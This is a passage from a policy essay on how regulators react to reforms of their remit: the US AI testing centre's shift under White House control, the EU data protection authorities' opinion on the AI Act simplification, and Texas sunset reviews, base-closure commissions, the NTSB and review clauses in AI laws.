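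In August the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, publicly claimed some of the same work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The same month, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

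In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy. About a week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office.

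On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute, NIST, was filling in. Its halt on publishing, which began as a temporary measure, was still in place after about five months.

None of these steps needed a new law. In June, a House committee voted unanimously to write the centre into statute, so anyone following only the bills in Congress might have thought its position was improving.

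### How much rests on unnamed sources

Much of this account comes from people who would not give their names, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

| Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Removal of the director in April | The Journal and the Associated Press both report it as fact; the link to the feud with Anthropic comes from unnamed officials |
| Instruction to take down the May announcement | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
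| The centre's absence from the security memo | The White House published the memo |
| Halt to public reports | The Associated Press reports the halt as fact, and Congress has asked about it; the instruction from Cairncross comes from unnamed people |
| The NSA's role in testing | Public remarks by a senior NSA official |
| Plan to move three senior officials | An unnamed White House official |
| Informal reporting to the White House | Two unnamed former officials |

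The halt to public reports is well established, but the motives behind it are not. The October and November stories partly support each other, though both could describe a single arrangement. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

Unnamed sources often have a side in the dispute they describe. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer. A senior Commerce official said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Both accounts could be true, though Commerce looks difficult in the first and generous in the second.

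If the Commerce official was right, Lutnick gave away part of his own authority in April, which Downs's theory of territory would not predict. But a cabinet secretary runs a very large department and may care little about such a small unit. The centre's staff had much more to lose, though its survival depended partly on Lutnick.

### Who defended the centre

None of the articles from the Journal, Reuters and the Associated Press quotes an objection from anyone speaking for the centre. Its leaders may have objected in private. The two former officials who voiced criticism to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for the centre's current staff.

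Administration officials upset with Cairncross came closest to complaining about turf. They thought the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Hindustan Times does not identify their departments, so they could have been protecting the centre, protecting their own influence or objecting to waste.

OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, was the centre's most prominent named defender. Around the time Trump signed the order, the company published a policy blueprint that called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated tests and had relationships with the leading companies. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI and other companies had talked to officials about preserving the centre's power.

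Companies don't often campaign to give their overseers more work. OpenAI may have done so because it values competent testing, which can help a company find dangerous flaws before release.

It may also have feared the new process. Analysts told the Journal that the process could affect companies' release plans if they worried that security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. The centre, by contrast, can't delay anything. Similarly, small banks helped the Federal Reserve keep its supervisory powers in 2010 because they preferred their existing examiners to new ones.

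OpenAI's request to give the centre more responsibilities suggests that it wanted more than a weak overseer, but that depends on what the responsibilities are. A company's defence of the centre is good evidence that it values strong oversight if it would also support giving the centre power to hold back a dangerous model. A company that would support only more money and more voluntary tests may prefer an overseer it can ignore.

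OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have also backed an alternative to government testing, in which outside firms evaluate models but the companies can limit their access and disregard their findings. A company can sincerely defend the centre and still make it less necessary by backing such firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would have if the largest companies relied on their own evaluators and contractors. Public and private testers could divide the work, for instance by having the government test for dangers that only people with access to secrets could recognise, but nobody has settled that division.

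None of this shows that developers have captured the centre. If they had, its findings would reflect it, perhaps in gentler assessments of the companies that lobby for it. That is hard to check now that public reports have stopped, so the secrecy could protect the centre whether it is captured or independent.

Critics with no jurisdiction at stake also commented. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in this area. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and diverts attention from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. His organisation campaigns on civil liberties, so he would probably distrust a larger role for the intelligence agencies in any case.

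### The case for closer White House control

The White House has a reasonable argument on security. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed public report on what a model can break into could help criminals as well as defenders. The NSA also knows about weaknesses and attack methods that it can't share widely, so it may be able to tell when a model has found something new that civilian testers might miss.

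A small centre within NIST also struggles to get other agencies to act on its findings. If its leaders worked alongside AI policymakers, their warnings might reach someone who could act on them. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

There is also a constitutional argument for letting the president direct the centre's work. Congress has not made the centre independent of the president, who, unlike the evaluators, was elected. Deciding what an executive-branch unit works on is ordinary management, even when the unit's staff and admirers dislike the decision.

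Officials could tamper with the centre's findings wherever it sits, since Lutnick could have interfered too, but the risk is greater when outsiders can't compare the findings with what officials say about them. David Sacks, an adviser who has since left his White House post, warned in June that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whichever body was in charge.

Security is a much better reason for withholding some reports than for withholding all of them. The centre used to publish comparisons of model performance, many of which would be of little use to an attacker. It could also delay a sensitive report until the developer had fixed the problem. The UK AI Security Institute works with security agencies, yet developers still publish some of its findings.

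Secrecy could also make the tests worse. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even in simple tasks such as booking a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. Outside researchers can find such faults in government tests only if they know how the tests work.

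### State officials and the 2025 moratorium

State officials opposed federal preemption much more openly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. A five-year version in the Senate failed to win support, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents.

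The attorneys general urged Congress to let states protect their citizens from the risks of AI. Opponents of the moratorium argued that local officials are often the first to hear about harm from facial recognition in schools, or from software that screens tenants and job applicants. They also objected that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had at first supported the moratorium, gave a similar reason for changing her mind.

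The attorneys general had some interest in the outcome, since the moratorium would have taken away laws they enforce. Voters elect them in most states, and a case against a large technology company can bring welcome publicity. But they had much less to lose than an agency that works mainly on data.

The governors' opposition is harder to attribute to partisan interest, because they praised the bill as a whole, their own party's main legislation that year, while opposing the moratorium within it. But governors still have a reason to dislike any federal law that limits what states can do.

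Supporters of the moratorium, including the US Chamber of Commerce, had a serious argument that California can set standards for people in other states, who have no vote in its elections. Companies often find it easier to follow California's rules everywhere than to run a separate version of a product there. State officials were badly placed to judge this argument, because a Californian regulator has little reason to see the state's influence elsewhere as a problem.

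Of the state bodies discussed here, the California Privacy Protection Agency had the most to lose from federal preemption, which could remove much of the law it exists to enforce. The agency and the attorneys general all objected publicly, but the agency, which sent staff to lobby Congress, seems to have put in more effort. The size of the threat may therefore affect how hard a body works to oppose a reform, even if it doesn't affect whether the body objects.

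In September 2026, attorneys general appealed to Congress to regulate AI without preempting state laws. Fewer joined this appeal than the one in 2025, but that is weak evidence that state officials have become more willing to accept preemption. An attorney general who wanted neither preemption nor new federal regulation could easily have joined the 2025 appeal and refused to join the later one.

### The European data protection authorities

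On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act. Six days later it formally consulted the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. EU law requires both to act independently.

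*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the general aim of simplification but asked for many changes. Some of these would protect the data protection authorities' own powers, and others have little to do with those powers.

#### Requests that would protect the authorities' powers

The main dispute concerned the powers of the Commission's AI Office. The Commission wanted the office alone to enforce the AI Act against systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company made both, and to have exclusive authority over AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The two bodies agreed that some centralisation would help, but warned that a national authority might be unable to act if the AI Office had not acted or did not want to act. They asked for a clear definition of the models involved and for close coordination with data protection authorities.

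They also wanted the articles of the law to exclude AI systems that EU institutions make or use, since the EDPS already oversees those. The Commission had put this exclusion only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that courts use to interpret the articles but that is not itself binding.

The two bodies also asked for data protection authorities to be involved in the Commission's planned EU-level regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for developing and testing new AI systems. The AI Act already involved these authorities in national sandboxes that use personal data, but the Commission's plan had no equivalent provision. The two bodies also wanted the EDPB to have an advisory role and an observer's seat on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the EDPS already had one.

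The data protection authorities were asking to join sandboxes even though taking part limits their power to fine companies. If an authority helps supervise a system in a sandbox and advises the company on data protection law, it can't later fine the company for following that advice in good faith. An authority might accept this limit because it wants influence over new technology, or simply because it wants companies to comply with the law from an early stage.

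The Commission also proposed that data protection authorities and other rights bodies get companies' AI Act documents through market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed a single point of contact as a way to reduce paperwork for companies, but insisted that it should only pass on requests and not judge whether those requests were necessary.

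#### Requests on other matters

The two authorities objected most firmly to the Commission's plan to drop a registration duty. The AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as some uses in hiring and policing, but lets a company decide that its own system is an exception. The company must then register that system in a public database. The authorities said that dropping this duty would make companies less accountable and encourage them to claim the exception without good reason. They also pointed out that the change would save little, since at most 1,485 companies would save €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total.

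They wanted companies to keep their duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough. The Commission's proposal would have replaced this duty with one on the Commission and national governments to encourage AI training for staff.

The Commission also wanted to let more companies use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. The authorities accepted this in principle but asked legislators to keep the existing test, which allows such use only where it is "strictly necessary", and to give examples of when the wider permission would apply.

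They were concerned about delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission wanted to postpone to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. They accepted some of the Commission's reasons but asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for certain duties, such as transparency.

#### What the authorities won

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* came into force on 27 July 2026. Its recitals show that legislators met several of the authorities' requests.

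| Request | Mainly protects their own powers? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let national authorities act if the AI Office doesn't | Yes | The AI Office keeps exclusive authority, with exceptions, but must answer a national request within four months |
| Exclude EU institutions' own systems from the AI Office's authority | Yes | A recital excludes them, as in the Commission's proposal |
| Involve data protection authorities in sandboxes | Yes | A recital provides for this where a system uses personal data |
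| Give the EDPB an advisory role and an observer's seat | Yes | The recitals on sandboxes mention neither |
| Keep registration | No | Kept, with less information required |
| Keep the "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data | No | Kept, with an example in the recital |
| Keep companies' duty on AI literacy | No | Kept in a weaker form |
| Limit the delay to high-risk rules | No | Main rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

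The authorities did at least as well on requests that had little to do with their own powers as on those that did. Their clearest defeat on jurisdiction was over the AI Office. Under Article 75 of the EU AI Act, the office is now "exclusively competent" for the systems listed there. Its authority also covers cases where two companies in the same group make the model and the system, which goes further than the Commission proposed. National authorities are entitled to a reply with reasons under the four-month rule, but the AI Office can still decline to act.

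The compromise on AI literacy kept a duty on companies but made it much easier to satisfy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge, whereas they now have to take measures to support its development.

Not every change that matched the Joint Opinion can be credited to it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the European Central Bank and two advisory committees also gave opinions, and that Parliament adopted its own amendments in March before agreeing a final text with national governments. Many legislators may have wanted to keep registration even without the Joint Opinion.

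#### Were the authorities defending themselves?

The authorities do fairly well on the earlier check for self-interest. About 28 of the opinion's 52 numbered paragraphs deal with registration, literacy, sensitive data and the delay, and about 15 with the authorities' own powers. Length is a crude measure, but the wording supports the same conclusion. The authorities warned that ending registration would "significantly decrease the accountability" of companies, whereas many of their requests about their own role were only for clarification.

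Registration partly serves the authorities' own interests, because those that protect fundamental rights can learn about a system before it reaches the market and ask questions early. The literacy duty is a better test of whether self-interest shapes their positions, because they gain almost nothing from it beyond better-informed companies.

Their leaders focused more on jurisdiction in their statements. In the EDPB and EDPS press release, EDPB chair Anu Talus said that data protection authorities "must maintain a central role" where AI uses personal data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the AI Office must not affect independent supervision of EU institutions' own AI. Each leader emphasised their own organisation's jurisdiction, although both also welcomed simplification and argued for fundamental rights.

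The authorities had good reason to look closely at the AI Office's new powers, because the office is part of the Commission, which had drafted a law that extended its own jurisdiction.

According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the final law expanded the EU AI Office's enforcement powers. Centralising enforcement may be sensible, since one specialised office can probably investigate a large developer better than many national authorities working separately.

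### Does legal independence explain who objected?

The bodies that objected openly were not always the ones with the most to lose.

| Body | Could the reformers punish it? | What it stood to lose | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | Yes, the administration can replace its leaders | Its public reports, senior staff and part of its field | No objection quoted in the main press reports |
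| State attorneys general | Not directly; Congress can't dismiss them | A small part of their work | Opposed the moratorium |
| California privacy agency | Not directly; it answers to the state | Much of the law it enforces | Opposed preemption and lobbied Congress |
| EU data protection authorities | Not easily; EU law protects their independence | Influence over some AI systems | Supported the aim but asked for changes |

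Regulators' independence fits this pattern better than the size of the threat to them. The attorneys general and the European authorities spoke openly when they faced modest losses, but the centre apparently did not when it faced a large one. The 2009 dispute over consumer finance also fits, because the bank regulators who criticised the president's plan did not need White House clearance for their testimony.

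Other factors may explain why some bodies spoke up and the centre said little. The Commission formally asked the European authorities for their opinion, which gave them an obvious occasion to object. California's agency had the support of its governor and attorney general. The centre had no permanent director for part of the year, and its acting head also had to run the rest of NIST, so it might have said little even if nobody would have punished it for speaking.

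The NSA is also part of the executive branch, but one of its senior officials spoke publicly about wanting access to every model. Dependent agencies can therefore be vocal when they are gaining work and their superiors approve, and their silence is informative mainly when they are losing work.

Four cases can't settle the question. If each body had an even chance of objecting, whatever its independence, this exact pattern would occur one time in 16. The evidence is even weaker because the cases aren't a random sample. Open objections attract attention, so a list of known disputes will overrepresent bodies that objected.

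A change in the centre's own position would be a better comparison. If Congress gave the centre's director real protection from dismissal and the centre then began to contest White House instructions in public, independence would be a more convincing explanation. A statute that only established the centre would be a poor test, because the administration could still replace a director who complained.

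## Scheduled reviews, expiry dates and outside reviewers

An agency that dislikes a reform usually gains from delay, because its mandate stays the same until legislators agree to change it. Some governments have tried to remove this advantage by scheduling reviews in advance, assigning them to outside reviewers, or letting a change take effect unless legislators stop it.

The sunset clause, the best known of these devices, ends an agency or law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted every agency to close within ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated could capture it. According to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), the idea delighted President Roosevelt, but he never acted on it. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976.

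### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas followed in 1977, and other governments often treat its version as the model. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public runs the reviews with its own staff. Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. **Expiry date.** State law gives each agency a date, typically 12 years ahead, on which it closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.
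2. **Self-evaluation.** The agency describes its work and performance and suggests problems to fix. Agencies that face a decision in 2027 had to do this by September 2025.
3. **Staff report.** The commission's staff spend three to eight months on a review. They consider whether Texas still needs the agency, whether another body does the same work, and whether the agency could protect the public with fewer restrictions.
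4. **Commission vote.** The agency responds to the report at a public hearing, where anyone may testify. The commission votes at a second meeting on what to recommend. It can also order changes in management that need no new law.
5. **Legislation.** The renewal bill goes through both houses and to the governor like any other bill, and legislators can rewrite it. If it fails, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

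The commission uses the agency's knowledge but doesn't rely on it alone. People can comment in confidence before the staff report comes out, and the staff don't pass their comments to the agency. This matters to someone who needs a licence from the agency and would be reluctant to criticise it openly.

The Sunset Advisory Commission counts 603 reviews since 1977, which led to the abolition of 42 agencies and programmes (7%) and the consolidation of 54 (9%). Some agencies have been reviewed several times, so the share of agencies that eventually closed must be higher. The categories also seem to have changed. McMurtry quotes 2001 commission figures of 44 abolished and 11 consolidated, and the total abolished can't have fallen since then unless somebody reclassified a few cases. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* describes the 54 as "abolished and transferred or consolidated", so the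 commission has probably moved agencies whose work continued elsewhere into that group.

The Texas Lottery Commission is a recent example. Reviewers found it passive and without a clear plan for its future, and in 2025 both bills to continue it failed. The commission closed that September, but the legislature moved the lottery and the regulation of charity bingo to the state's general licensing department. The lottery now has an expiry date in 2029.

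Most of the reviews' effect comes from changes to agencies that survive. The commission says that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. One review led legislators to cut the number of types of alcohol licence and permit from 75 to 36. The rate is high partly because ten of the 12 commissioners are legislators, who presumably avoid recommending what their colleagues would reject.

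The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it has cost. It has an interest in reporting a large figure, since legislators nearly abolished it in 1993.

### What happened in other states

By 1982, 36 states had some kind of sunset law, and by 1990, 12 of them had stopped using theirs. The political scientist Richard Kearney, whom McMurtry quotes, found that reviews took a lot of time and money, that the groups affected lobbied hard, and that fewer agencies closed than people had expected.

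Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that some of the states that gave up sunset laws had ended public bodies, including 28 in Arkansas and 50 in Illinois. Apart from Illinois, the states that gave up had legislatures with little capacity for detailed reviews, often because members worked part-time and had few staff. Daniels cites other research that found weak legislatures were also the most likely to adopt sunset laws, as a way to gain power over state agencies.

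Other states dropped their sunset laws later. South Carolina did so in 1998, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, and Florida followed in 2011. By about 1990, Florida had closed 90 bodies but created 104 new ones.

Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected 505 reviews from 11 states. Of these, 104 (21%) ended a board or law. More than half of the reviews came from Ohio, which examines many small committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11%.

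The evidence on wider effects is mixed. Jonathan Waller found in 2009 that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference could have been due to chance. Sobel and Dove (2016) compared states' procedures for reviewing regulation and found that sunset provisions reduced regulation the most. Both findings could be right, because most of the cost of regulation falls on firms and never appears in a state's budget.

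Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, estimate that sunset provisions raised states' economic output per person by almost 60%. This is very hard to believe, because few policies have effects that large. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, gives 27% within ten years of adoption. He adds that the effect shrinks when they exclude states without a good comparison. When they instead compared each state with a weighted mix of similar ones, only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. Tennessee also attracted several large car plants from the 1980s onwards, which might explain some of the gain.

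Quandt's other finding is more plausible. He thinks most of the gains come from the first rounds of review, which clear a backlog of low-value agencies, and that the surviving agencies then learn how to pass. The Texas figures fit this. In 2001 the commission claimed $42.50 in savings per dollar spent. A Nevada study that Baugus and Bose cite put the figure at $27 in 2009, and it is now $17. The methods used to calculate the figure may also have changed.

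None of these studies measured whether agencies resisted reform less. The closest evidence comes from legislators. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator quoted by Baugus and Bose, said legislators struggle to get answers from an agency unless it needs their votes to continue.

### Why the default matters

If a bill must pass the House, pass the Senate and win the governor's signature, and has a 60% chance at each stage, its chance of becoming law is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

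Under ordinary law, a bill to abolish an agency has a 21.6% chance of passing, so the agency has a 78.4% chance of surviving. Under a sunset law, the agency survives only if a bill to renew it passes. If that bill has the same 21.6% chance, the agency's chance of surviving falls from 78.4% to 21.6%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the agency.

Real renewal bills pass much more often, because most legislators don't want to close most agencies. In the states Baugus and Bose studied, excluding Ohio, about 89% of boards and laws survived review. A bill with a 96% chance of passing each of three stages would succeed about as often. Legislators ended some of the remaining boards and laws deliberately, so the renewals they wanted passed at an even higher rate.

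Suppose the House, the Senate and the governor each have an 80% chance of wanting to keep an agency. Under ordinary law the agency closes only if all three want to close it, while under a sunset law it closes if any one of them does. The three decisions aren't independent, however.

| | Agency survives under ordinary law | Agency survives under a sunset law |
|---|---|---|
| The three decide independently | 99.2% | 51.2% |
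| The three always agree | 80% | 80% |

If one party controls all three, they may nearly always agree, and the default will hardly matter, but it matters a lot when they disagree. In the earlier model of bureaucratic drift, the agency gained from disagreement because its opponents couldn't assemble a majority to correct it. An expiry date reverses this, since the agency's supporters have to assemble a majority to renew it.

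Expiry also has to be a credible default. In 2019 the Texas legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board, and Governor Greg Abbott kept it open until 2021 by executive order, using emergency powers from a hurricane two years earlier. Texas did let its dental board expire in the 1990s, but later recreated it.

### Who gains leverage from an expiry date

Opponents of an agency can use the threat of expiry to demand changes that they could not pass as a separate bill. Suppose the agency is at 7 on the drift model's 0-to-10 scale of strictness, where 0 now means no agency. That suits the House and the governor, but the Senate would prefer 2.

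Under ordinary law the agency stays at 7, because the House won't pass a weaker bill. Under a sunset law, the Senate can refuse to renew the agency unless the others accept 2. The threat is credible because the Senate is closer to 0 than to 7. The House prefers 2 to no agency, so it gives in.

If the Senate's ideal were 5, it would lose more from expiry than from the agency continuing at 7, so the House could ignore its threat to let the agency expire. An expiry date therefore gives the most leverage to people who would rather have no regulator than the present one. Sometimes they will be right about the agency, but they will often include the firms it has regulated most strictly, and their allies. An agency that expects this may go easier on those firms as its renewal approaches.

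A politician may block an agency's renewal for reasons unrelated to the agency. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board and four smaller licensing boards. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, had used the renewal bill to force a special session on property taxes and on which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session and legislators renewed the boards, but neither of Patrick's priorities became law. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, complains that interest groups use these "must pass" renewal bills to expand government.

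Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should lapse after 19 years. James Madison replied in 1790 that lobbying and bargaining around each expiry would bring instability. Gersen (2007) considers this a weaker objection than Madison's other one, that nobody can say where one generation ends and the next begins. Baugus and Bose looked for signs that legislators threaten boards to attract donations. They concluded that this surely happens sometimes, but that a review once a decade brings in too little money to explain why states have sunset laws.

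Expiry can also let legislators end a law that few would want to vote to repeal. In 1978 Congress created the office of independent counsel, a prosecutor for cases against senior officials, for an initial five years. It renewed the law several times but let it lapse in 1999, after investigations had hurt presidents of both parties. Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel who had investigated President Clinton, told a Senate committee that year not to renew it. His testimony was unusually credible because he was arguing against his own office, though the law let him finish his existing investigations.

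### Closing military bases as a package

A legislator may agree that the government has too many facilities and still fight to keep the one that employs local voters. This happened with American military bases. After a 1977 law required studies and advance notice before a large closure, the Defense Department closed no major base for about a decade.

Congress then handed the choice to commissions, which completed five rounds of base closures. A special law governed the first round in 1988. In the next four, the defense secretary proposed a list of bases to close or shrink, using published criteria and a plan for the size of the armed forces. A commission appointed by the president, with the Senate's consent, held hearings and could change the list if the secretary had departed substantially from the criteria. The president had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, it took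 effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it within 45 days.

Congress could block the whole list of base closures but could not remove individual bases. Members from affected districts could vote to block it and tell their voters so, but other members had little reason to join them. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the list.

| Round | Major bases closed |
|---|---|
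| 1988 | 16 |
| 1991 | 26 |
| 1993 | 28 |
| 1995 | 27 |
| 2005 | A little over 20 |

The commissions sometimes overruled the department. In 2005 the commission kept open a submarine base in Connecticut and a naval shipyard in Maine that the department had wanted to close. The forecasts for that round were unreliable. The GAO found that its cost rose from $21 billion to about $35 billion, while the expected net savings over 20 years fell from about $36 billion to about $10 billion. The department asked for further rounds in the 2010s, but Congress refused.

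The method may not work for a single regulator. Closing 25 bases together hurts perhaps 25 districts and slightly benefits more than 400 others. A bill about one regulator doesn't group changes this way, so the political contest is the same as before. Legislators could put 20 regulators on one list, but most members of Congress sit on a committee that would lose some jurisdiction, so a majority could form more easily against the list.

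The Defense Department also proposed the closures itself, and the commissions helped it overcome resistance in Congress. Reformers of a regulator usually want help overcoming resistance from the agency. The bases could also be roughly compared on cost and military value, but nobody has a common measure for comparing a bank supervisor with a food inspector.

In 2018 Congress created a similar commission for veterans' hospitals, but it failed despite closely copying the original. The Department of Veterans Affairs published its recommendations in March 2022. That June a group of senators from both parties announced that they would not confirm the commissioners. The process stopped, because without a commission the default was to leave the hospitals as they were.

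### An investigator with no powers: the National Transportation Safety Board

Some outside reviewers, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, can only make recommendations. The board investigates American air crashes and other serious transport accidents. It began in 1967 with administrative ties to the Transportation Department, which includes the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress made the board fully independent in the mid-1970s so that it could criticise the department freely.

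The board can't write rules, ground aircraft or fine anyone. After an investigation it publishes its findings and sends recommendations to whoever could prevent another accident. The Transportation Department has 90 days to say whether it will follow recommendations addressed to it, and must give reasons if it won't.

Over the history of the National Transportation Safety Board, the FAA has acted acceptably on roughly 80% of the board's recommendations. That figure might be too low, because the board itself decides what counts as acceptable, or too high, because the board may sometimes ask only for what it expects to get. An acceptable response can also take years. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996 and killed 230 people, the board called for measures to keep flammable vapour out of tanks. The FAA first thought this impractical for airliners and issued its rule in 2008,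 after its engineers had helped develop a simpler system.

The board gains no staff or jurisdiction when the FAA accepts its advice, so its recommendations are fairly free of the self-interest that makes an agency's own views hard to judge. But the board doesn't have to weigh costs as the FAA does. For decades it has wanted children under two to have their own seats and restraints instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The FAA has refused, arguing that the extra fare would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous than flying. The FAA may well be right, and because it must give reasons, outsiders can check its argument.

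Most of the board's recommendations concern safety rules rather than the FAA's mandate. The main change to that mandate came in 1996, when Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air travel. Congress did this after a crash killed 110 people in Florida that May, but before the board had finished its investigation. Crashes get more attention than ordinary reports, so a similar board in a field with few visible disasters would probably find it harder to get its advice accepted.

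### Review and expiry clauses in AI law

Frontier AI laws contain a few provisions of this kind, though none of those below sets an expiry date for an oversight body.

| Provision | Who reviews | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | The European Commission | Its own evaluation, with the views of Parliament, national governments and others | The law and the AI Office's powers stay the same |
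| California's SB 53 | The state's Department of Technology | Technical developments, research, standards and outside comments | The definitions stay the same |
| Draft Great American AI Act, section 121 | Congress, when it decides on renewal | Whatever Congress chooses to consider | States get back their power to regulate AI development |

#### The EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028. Because the office is part of the Commission, the Commission will in effect evaluate itself. It must report on whether the office has enough powers and whether it needs an upgrade or more resources, but the article doesn't require it to consider whether the office has too many powers.

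By August 2029 the Commission must also report on how well the law is working, including whether a separate EU agency should deal with any shortcomings in enforcement. Such an agency could take work away from the Commission, so the theories of territory and autonomy both suggest that the Commission will be reluctant to recommend one. The European Parliament can't easily set one up without the Commission's support, because in most areas only the Commission can propose EU laws.

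The evidence requirement is better because the Commission must take account of the positions of Parliament, the member states and other relevant bodies, so the data protection authorities could repeat their concerns about the office's exclusive powers. It must also send its evaluation to Parliament, where critics can compare it with their own. But legislators expanded the office's powers in July 2026, two years before the first evaluation is due. If large changes can come first, the review may end up justifying decisions that legislators have already made.

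#### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53 assigns the review of its definitions to a department with much less at stake than a regulator reviewing its own mandate. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department mainly manages the state government's own technology. It doesn't receive developers' incident reports or enforce the law, so a wider definition would bring it little or no extra work.

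The department must consider scientific research, thresholds in other laws, and comments from academics, companies and the open-source community. It must also consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. These criteria are sensible, but the department mostly buys and runs computer systems, so it may need outside help to apply them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advised that governments should be able to adapt thresholds over time and replace the metric itself if it stops being useful. SB 53 follows this only partly, because the department can recommend a change but the legislature has to pass it. If an update had to pass three stages, with a 60% chance at each, even an uncontroversial one would fail most of the time. The legislature could improve those odds by letting the department's recommendations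 take effect unless a majority of either house objected, although California courts might not allow one house that power.

The review is also narrow, because the department will look only at which developers the law covers, not at whether publishing safety frameworks reduces risk or whether the right state office receives the reports. But an annual review suits a fast-moving technology much better than Texas's typical 12-year review cycle.

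#### Three years of federal preemption

The draft Great American AI Act would block state laws for three years. According to Mondaq, the block would then expire unless Congress reauthorised it, so opponents of preemption would only need to stop a reauthorisation bill. Congress and the developers would have to show that federal rules were working if they wanted the block to continue.

In 1998 Congress passed a similar temporary ban, which barred states for three years from taxing internet access. Gersen quotes a senator who was already calling the law "supposedly temporary" in 2003. Congress kept extending it, sometimes in large spending bills that had to pass for other reasons, and made it permanent in 2016. An extension in such a bill doesn't have to pass each stage on its own merits, so the simple calculation overstates how much an expiry date protects the states.

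Expiry would also restore the states' legal authority, but not the staff who had used it. New York might close its new AI office during the three years, and its specialists would find other work. The state could then need a year or two to rebuild the office before it could enforce the law, and members of Congress might cite that gap as a reason to extend preemption.

#### Would an expiry date suit a frontier AI regulator?

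*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warns that regulatory regimes are hard to change once governments commit to them. That is a reason to make legislators reconsider early ones. An expiry date would do that, but it would also give a few large developers a regular opportunity to demand concessions. The main danger is that one chamber might prefer no regulator at all, as in the example above. A regulator that might close in three years would also struggle to recruit experts who could earn far more at the companies it oversees.

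Legislators could put the expiry date on the technical rules instead of on the regulator. An outdated threshold would then lapse unless somebody defended it, while the regulator kept its staff and its legal right to information. Developers could still try to block a replacement rule, but they could no longer threaten the regulator's existence.

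## Funding, breadth of remit, appointments and transfer terms

Scheduled reviews and expiry dates take some of the decision about a reform away from the agency. Legislators can also change what the agency stands to lose, while leaving it free to argue its case. An agency has less reason to oppose a reform if its budget, its staff and most of its work would survive.

### Where the money comes from

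An agency has less reason to resist losing authority over particular firms or products if its income doesn't come from them. Congress set up this kind of funding for the regulator of company auditors. Auditing is nearly as concentrated as frontier AI, with four accounting firms auditing most large American companies.

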